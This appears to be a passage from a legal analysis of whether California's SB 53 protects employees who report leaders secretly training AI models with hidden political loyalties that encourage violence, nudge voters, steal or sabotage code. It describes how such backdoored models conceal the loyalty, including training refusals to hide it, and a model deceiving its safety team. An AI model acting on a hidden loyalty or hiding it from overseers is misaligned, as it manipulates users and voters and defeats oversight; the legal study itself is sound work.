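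Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 training conversations included many in which the model refuses to encourage violence, either because the user's views do not meet the condition or because a different politician would benefit. When they trained one model without these refusals, it showed the loyal behavior in 22% of the conversations that did not meet the condition and in 19% of those about other politicians. Leaders who want the loyalty to stay hidden therefore have good reason to include the refusals. An engineer who finds them in a company's training data can show that somebody chose whose violence to encourage.

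The wording of the encouragement also matters, because general praise for political violence is often protected speech, which would not be a crime if a human offered it. Since 2019, California has also required that someone convicted of murder as a principal personally acted with malice, except for some killings committed during other serious crimes. A person who urged a beating that turned out to be fatal may therefore not be guilty of murder, but encouraging the beating could still qualify because assault is also on SB 53's list. The list omits the separate offense of soliciting a murder that never takes place, but this should not matter, because the employee is predicting an incident in which someone acts on the encouragement.

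A company could also argue that the user provides human supervision of the conversation. But the model is manipulating the user, who doesn't know about the loyalty behind its advice. Unless the leaders choose which users to encourage, the employee's argument that nobody is overseeing the encouragement is stronger.

#### More than 50 victims in one attack

The size of the harm is the greatest obstacle in the incitement case. In the Florida State shooting, two people died and six others were shot, according to WLRN. A model that encouraged ten such attacks in different cities could contribute to 80 deaths and injuries without any single incident passing the threshold. A gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people and wounded hundreds in 2017, but attacks that large are rare, and the employee would have to explain why this model could plausibly cause one.

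A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the share of encouraged users who act. Suppose that an assistant has 100 million users, that one in 100,000 meets the condition, and that the model encourages 70% of those people, as Lamerton and Roger's models did in their main tests. The model would then encourage 700 people. If one in 100 of them acted on it, there would be seven attacks, and if one attack in 100 killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 7%. A court might well call that material. But if only one in 1,000 of the people encouraged acted on it, the chance would fall to about 0.7%. All these figures except the 70% are invented, and a company would dispute every one of them.

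Details of the plan could make up for the uncertainty. Training conversations that steer many users toward the same rally or vote-counting center on the same day are better evidence of one large incident than conversations that encourage each user separately, which suggest scattered attacks. Examples about bombs or crowds are stronger evidence than examples about confronting a single official. If the model also gave expert help with releasing a nerve agent, the danger would fall under the weapons item, and the employee would not have to prove anything about murder or human oversight.

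An engineer could also answer questions that outside prosecutors have trouble with. In September 2026 Uthmeier said his office was looking into how far executives were involved in chatbots' behavior, and asked, "What designs? What intentionality was there?" WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that he wants new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime. In the incitement case, the order and the training files would show both the design and the intent, even if the expected number of victims was too small to meet SB 53's threshold.

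## Could covert election influence qualify?

Unlike the model in the incitement case, which urges someone to commit a crime, this model only nudges voters toward the leader's candidate during ordinary conversations about politics. Experiments suggest that such a model could change opinions and perhaps some votes. But a distorted election is not a catastrophe under SB 53, so an employee who reports the order would almost certainly need some other basis for protection.

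### Could a model change how people vote?

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for a candidate in conversations with potential voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the American conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than video advertisements usually do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters toward Trump, and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters toward Harris. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained in a follow-up weeks later.

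These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). Users would get no such warning about a hidden loyalty, which would probably help the leaders. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans discussed common economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that the model's training might have biased it toward one political side, and gave one group details of the political donations and statements of OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman. The chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased.

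Leaders who control a model's training can also make it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Post-training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Information about the individual user added less than one point. One post-training method raised a small open model's effect from about six points to about nine, matching a much larger commercial model. The post-training and instructions also made the models less accurate.

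*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, without telling participants which they were talking to. On ten British policy issues, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The AI did better because it wrote more, about 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and its lead disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. A model that subtly slants everyday answers cannot fill them with arguments for one candidate, so its effect per conversation is probably much smaller.

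The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A nudge would therefore work best shortly before an election, or if the model repeated it often, though the study did not test repetition.

Ballots are secret, so researchers usually rely on what people say or on other actions they take. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Opinions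 moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did. If voting works the same way, a model might affect an election more by getting sympathetic people to vote than by converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and the study did not measure voting.

Even a small effect could decide a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes, so 5,890 voters switching sides would have reversed the result. If an assistant changed the vote of one user in 200, it would have needed to reach about 1.2 million Georgia voters, roughly a quarter of those who voted. That rate is invented, but an employee could reasonably believe that a widely used model could swing a close race.

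### Why the definition does not fit

A danger disclosure requires a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property loss, and a changed election result is neither. California's theft law covers money, labor, and real or personal property, but not votes. An employee might argue instead that the winner obtains the office's salary by deceiving voters. In *United States v. Turner* (2006), a Kentucky case, a federal appeals court rejected a similar theory under the mail fraud statute. Even if the argument succeeded, no official's salary comes close to $1 billion.

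Persuasion is not among the listed kinds of conduct either, which include help with a weapon, cyberattacks and the named crimes. The employee's best option is the item on evading control, but it is a poor fit for a model that only persuades, and the harm would still be of the wrong type.

The product bias case fails for the same reasons. Rivals may lose sales and users may make worse choices, but lost sales are probably not a loss of property, and recommending a product is not listed conduct. The danger would be more serious if the assistant hid a deadly defect in a car made by the leader's other company, but the employee would still have to show that hiding it was one of the listed kinds of conduct.

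In the election case, section 1102.5 may offer more protection, because the order could violate campaign finance law. Federal law forbids corporations to contribute to federal candidates, and it generally treats spending coordinated with a campaign as a contribution. Leaders who planned the nudges with the candidate's staff may have broken that law, although it is unclear whether a chatbot's slanted answers count as spending. Leaders who did not coordinate with the campaign are in a better legal position, because corporations may spend independently on politics. The disclosure rules for such spending mainly cover express appeals for votes, which a subtle slant does not include.

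### If a manipulated election leads to violence

The best argument for coverage is that a manipulated election could lead to violence on the scale that SB 53 requires. The obvious example is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the building to stop Congress from confirming his defeat.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted at least seven deaths linked to the attack and assaults on at least 174 police officers. The seven include people who died of natural causes and officers who killed themselves days later, so a company would dispute some of them. The figure for officers does not separate serious injuries from minor ones. If all seven deaths counted, 44 serious injuries, or about one for every four officers assaulted, would pass the threshold for deaths and serious injuries.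 Serious injuries to rioters would count too. The attack was therefore close to the threshold and may have passed it.

The property damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Federal prosecutors put the losses at about $2.9 million, including some police costs. The Government Accountability Office estimated total costs of about $2.7 billion, but that figure includes government spending on security and the response, which is not property damage.

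An employee could cite the attack to show that political violence after an election is foreseeable. The violence after Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007 was deadlier, killing more than 1,000 people, but it took place over weeks in many parts of the country, and a court might count it as many incidents. The employee would also need to explain why this particular election could lead to violence on a similar scale, for example by citing recent armed clashes between the parties rather than a general worry about polarization.

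Material contribution is harder to show. If the manipulation succeeds and nobody notices, the losing side has no new reason to riot. Violence becomes more likely if people discover the loyalty, so a company could argue that the danger comes from its exposure, perhaps even from the employee's own report. The employee could answer that the leaders created the scandal by giving the order. However, the crowd at the Capitol acted on false claims of fraud, which suggests people may turn violent whether or not anyone has manipulated the vote. Rioters, candidates and the media would be more direct causes of any violence than a slanted chatbot.

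The conduct requirement would still be an obstacle for an employee who overcame these problems, because people, not the model, would commit any riot that followed weeks of subtle persuasion. The argument would work only if the model went beyond subtle persuasion, for example by urging users to attack a vote-counting center, and the election case would then become the incitement case.

#### When the beneficiary holds office

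A company might also invoke SB 53's exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" if the beneficiary is a president or a member of Congress. The exclusion would matter only if the violence argument had succeeded, and the company's argument should usually fail because an incumbent's re-election campaign is not a government activity. Federal law also forbids most federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election. The President and Vice President are exempt from that rule, but that does not make their campaigns government activity.

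The exclusion might apply if a federal agency openly paid the company to have its assistant describe a new benefit favorably just before an election, even though this helped the incumbent. If the agency hid its role, it would probably violate Congress's restrictions on spending for covert propaganda.

### Google's promises about manipulation

Even if the election case does not qualify as a danger, an employee could still make a violation disclosure if the order broke the company's framework. This route seems more promising at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, but Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the new category as covering models so persuasive that they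 could change users' beliefs.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the threshold but calls it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional harm "at severe scale" could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this by measuring participants' attitudes before and after they interact with a model and by looking at their behavior. An election sounds like a high-stakes context, though the framework does not list which contexts count.

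Suppose, purely hypothetically, that leaders at Google ordered the election case. An employee would have trouble finding a promise that the order broke, for three reasons:

- The threshold concerns how strongly a model can manipulate someone, whereas the election case depends on how many people the model talks to. A model that nudges 50 million users very slightly could swing an election without reaching the threshold.
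- Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by insiders. Senior leaders have usually passed those checks and can get access.
- For models that reach the threshold, Google recommends security measures that "may include" reviewing training data for signs of tampering. The word "may" makes it difficult to call a missing review a broken promise.

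The framework contains some firmer commitments. Google states that after a post-training run, it assesses various versions of a model for material changes in capability. Because post-training can make a model much more persuasive, an order to skip those assessments could breach the framework even if the leaders wanted only a mild slant. Google also promises not to externally release a model that has reached the threshold until an internal governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. Leaders who hid the loyalty from that body would undermine the review, though the company could say that the review still took place.

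#### Do promises beyond the statute count?

Even a clear breach of a company's promises about manipulation might not violate SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company could argue that its promises about manipulation fall outside this definition because changing beliefs is not a catastrophic risk, and that including them in the framework document does not make them enforceable. It could also argue that companies would stop making voluntary promises if each one exposed them to a penalty.

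The employee could reply that the act requires a company to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and does not divide the framework into binding and optional parts. Readers of a published safety plan cannot easily tell which promises the company considers optional. Google also lists manipulation among the severe risks in its plan, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and some forms of manipulation could lead to mass casualties. An employee could argue that the threshold helps manage catastrophic risk even if many uses of a manipulative model would not be catastrophic.

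The company's reading fits the definition better when a promise concerns only political opinion. But many steps in a framework serve several purposes. If leaders skip an assessment that would also have checked for dangerous hacking ability, they have broken a promise about catastrophic risk, whatever their motive. An employee should therefore rely on a skipped step like this rather than on the section about manipulation. Google does not state in the document that this is the framework SB 53 requires, so the employee should also confirm which document the company publishes for that purpose.

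### Should a catastrophic-risk law cover political harm?

Supporters of covering political harm can argue that a stolen election may do more lasting damage than a billion-dollar accident, since the winners gain power over the officials who would investigate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could sway political contests by deciding which positions their models argue for. They also found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so users may be unable to protect themselves.

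Opponents can answer that deaths and dollar losses are easier to count than political influence. Models may also favor one side without anyone intending it. In a commentary on the *Nature* study quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai note that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. A law against slanted answers would let the state's elected Attorney General, who usually belongs to a political party, decide what counts as neutral, and it would raise free speech problems. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI-generated election content, one of them on First Amendment grounds. Persuasion effects also fade quickly, which is another reason to doubt that political influence belongs in the same category as biological weapons.

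These objections are strong against a duty to keep models politically neutral, but weaker against a rule protecting an employee who reveals that leaders secretly ordered a political loyalty. To apply that rule, the state would have to decide only whether the leaders gave the order and concealed it, not whether each of the model's answers was fair. The rule would address deception rather than catastrophe, and it could also protect employees in the product bias case.

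## Would earlier drafts of the bill have covered these orders?

No draft of SB 53 seems to have treated a manipulated election as a catastrophe. But the draft of 8 July 2025 would have covered nearly every form of the agent theft case, and more forms of code sabotage than the enacted law does. It would also have protected almost anyone at the company who learned of the order. Courts sometimes use drafting history to interpret unclear words, so the wording that lawmakers removed may affect what the enacted law covers.

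Senator Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. By March it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, recorded no timely opposition and said the bill was meant to help "those closest to the development of this technology" raise concerns. On 8 July Wiener added the transparency duties, and trade associations objected. The bill changed twice more, through amendments an Assembly committee proposed on 16 July and a much larger set on 5 September.

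### What changed after July

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the 16 July hearing, sets out the bill's 8 July text. The table compares that text with the enacted law, using the Labor Code's definitions.

| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
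| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding falls in share value | Disputed |
| How the harm arises | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Single incident | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower |
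| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Mostly narrower |
| Danger an employee may disclose | Any catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from one | Narrower |
| Unauthorized change to model weights | Always a critical safety incident | An incident only if harm results | Narrower |
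| Model deceives its developer, outside a test for deception | Always an incident | An incident only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrower |
| Who is protected | All employees and officers, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Narrower |

The July text also had no exclusions for public information or lawful federal activity. The item on evading control stayed almost the same.

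Only the lower casualty threshold clearly widened coverage. The committee proposed it on 16 July, and Wiener accepted it. A planted weakness in hospital software that could kill or seriously injure 70 people would meet the current threshold but not the earlier one. The list of crimes became mostly narrower. It lost crimes such as kidnapping and arson, though it now includes simple assault, which is not a serious felony. Keeping kidnapping would have helped an employee who warned that a model in military systems might seize a head of state.

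### Agent theft

The July text would have removed nearly every obstacle in the agent theft case. Ten months of small thefts from millions of accounts probably do not make up a single incident, but the July text would have counted them together as a "scheme". Its words "rights in money" would also have made clear that a bank balance counts.

The July text's only test of human involvement was how much humans intervened, so a leader who watched the thefts without stepping in would not have taken them outside the law. If a leader sent a coded message to start each theft and the agent did the rest, that could still have counted as "limited" intervention. The employee's argument would have been weaker if the leader had also chosen the method and approved each transfer.

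Most importantly, the employee would not have had to show a danger to public health or safety. A plan to drain $1.2 billion from a few wealthy investment funds would have qualified under the July draft, but it probably does not qualify now.

### Code sabotage

A model that plants weaknesses for intruders to use later is plainly assisting in a cyberattack. Under the July text, the employee would not have had to argue that planting them was itself an attack, and it would not have mattered whether a human directed the operation.

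The July text's broader wording on schemes could also have covered break-ins at thousands of firms over two years, if they destroyed data worth more than $1 billion in total. Such break-ins could be one scheme, though probably not one incident.

If the weakness only interrupted the firms' sales, the employee would still have struggled to prove the loss. A "right in money" suggests money that a firm owns or is owed, not money it might have made from sales.

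### Election influence

Months of slanted conversations would fit the phrase "course of conduct" well, but the July text still would not have covered the election case. Votes are not rights in money or property, and persuasion was not among the dangerous capabilities the text listed.

The omission was probably deliberate. In its July and September analyses, the committee warned that chatbots can out-persuade humans and that many people could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors", which is close to the election case. Lawmakers had this warning and kept a definition limited to casualties and financial loss, which makes it harder to argue that the enacted definition implicitly covers political harm.

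An even earlier draft would not have helped. The text the California Legislature published on 27 March covered any Penal Code offense that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding one. This would have made the conduct in the incitement case much easier to prove, but the draft still required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in financial damage.

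But the July text would have given an employee another way to report the election case. If the chief executive gave the order without the board's knowledge, the training was probably an unauthorized modification of the weights, which the July text made a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. The company would have had 15 days from discovery to report it to the Attorney General. If it missed the deadline, any employee who knew could have made a violation disclosure without predicting what the loyalty would do. The same would have applied to the product bias case, but not to an order that a fully informed board approved.

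The September amendments largely closed this route by requiring harm. They also narrowed when a model deceiving its developer counts as an incident. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report a model that lied to the safety team to protect a political loyalty, even if the lie did not point to any catastrophic risk.

### Who lost protection

The July text would have given an engineer who improves a model's French the same protection as the head of safety. It would also have given that protection to a corporate officer, and probably to a board member whose work included managing catastrophic risk and who found out what the chief executive had done.

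The July text gave contractors less protection than employees, covering them only if they worked on assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. A freelancer who wrote training conversations might not have qualified. Removing contractors from the bill mattered most for outside evaluators, because the July text had barred developers from using contracts to stop evaluation firms and their staff from going to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that the removal left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) unprotected.

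The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to calling contractors "employees" because this could cause confusion about workers' legal status. They suggested a new category of "covered person" that would include both employees and contractors. Lawmakers instead created the category of "covered employee" and left contractors out, so on this point the law is narrower than these critics had proposed. Newsom's proposals of November 2026 would protect contractors again.

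It is unclear who asked for these changes. San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details and that his office declined to name the people involved. His spokesman confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

### How courts treat deleted words

California courts start with the words of a statute and usually consult its drafting history only if those words have more than one reasonable meaning. Courts that consult the history can give deleted wording considerable weight. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeals court called the Legislature's rejection of a specific provision "most persuasive" evidence that the act does not include it.

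In *Berry v. American Express Publishing* (2007), a cardholder sued under a consumer law that covers "goods or services". Early drafts of that law had also covered "money" and "credit", but lawmakers removed both words. The appeals court relied partly on that deletion when it held that the law did not cover credit cards.

Under *Kaufman & Broad v. Performance Plastering* (2005), courts may consider committee analyses, which legislators could read before voting, but generally not a lawmaker's private view of what a bill meant. A court would therefore give the September analysis far more weight than anything Wiener or a lobbyist told a newspaper.

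The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection helps companies because the committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "in several significant ways" to address opponents' concerns. Its list of changes covers the definitions, the incidents and the removal of contractors. The Legislature's summary for the full Assembly vote repeats the list without giving that reason, but it refers members to the committee's analysis.

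How much a deletion proves depends on what the deleted words did:

- The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" is the company's best evidence. The trade associations had complained that these words vastly expanded the bill, and lawmakers took them out without a substitute. A court is unlikely to read them back into "single incident".
- The removal of "assist in" a cyberattack is good evidence that helping a human hacker no longer counts. It is weaker evidence about a model that plants a weakness by itself. The associations had objected that ordinary software can also assist in attacks, which is a complaint about general-purpose tools and has little to do with a model trained to sabotage its own users.
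- The change from "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" shows that lawmakers wanted models to act more independently before the law applied. But neither version mentions an order given during training, so the change does not settle whether such an order counts as oversight.

Removing "rights in money" may help the employee. A company could cite *Berry*, where lawmakers also deleted "money", but they did not replace it there. The committee's July amendments to SB 53, by contrast, replaced "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" and defined property as "tangible or intangible". At that stage, the provisions protecting employees used the Business and Professions Code's definition of catastrophic risk, so the broad meaning of property applied to them too. The Labor Code may therefore lack a definition of property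 only because the drafters failed to copy it when they separated the two sets of provisions.

The associations' letter suggested that the bill leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, among other things, but the enacted law still covers extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks. An employee can therefore argue that lawmakers narrowed these items but kept them, and that reading them so narrowly that they become nearly useless goes further than the Legislature did.

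### Liberal construction and "malicious uses"

Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, and its findings list "malicious uses" of AI as a source of catastrophic risk. Both passages support a broad reading, but both were already in the July draft. In that draft, the finding matched a definition that covered people who use a model to help with hacking. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition but kept the finding. A company can argue that both passages are left over from a broader bill, and the employee can answer that lawmakers removed a great deal in September but chose to keep these passages.

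The California Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009), which involved the same consumer law as *Berry*. That law also requires liberal construction, but the court held that it did not cover life insurance. One reason was that the Legislature had based it on a model law that expressly mentioned insurance, and had left the word out.

By the same reasoning, the instruction in SB 53 cannot restore coverage of contractors or long-running schemes. It can help where the bill's wording is unclear, as with "oversight" and the duties that make someone a covered employee. An engineer whose job only partly concerns safety can therefore expect more help from it than one who reports a plan for ten months of small thefts.
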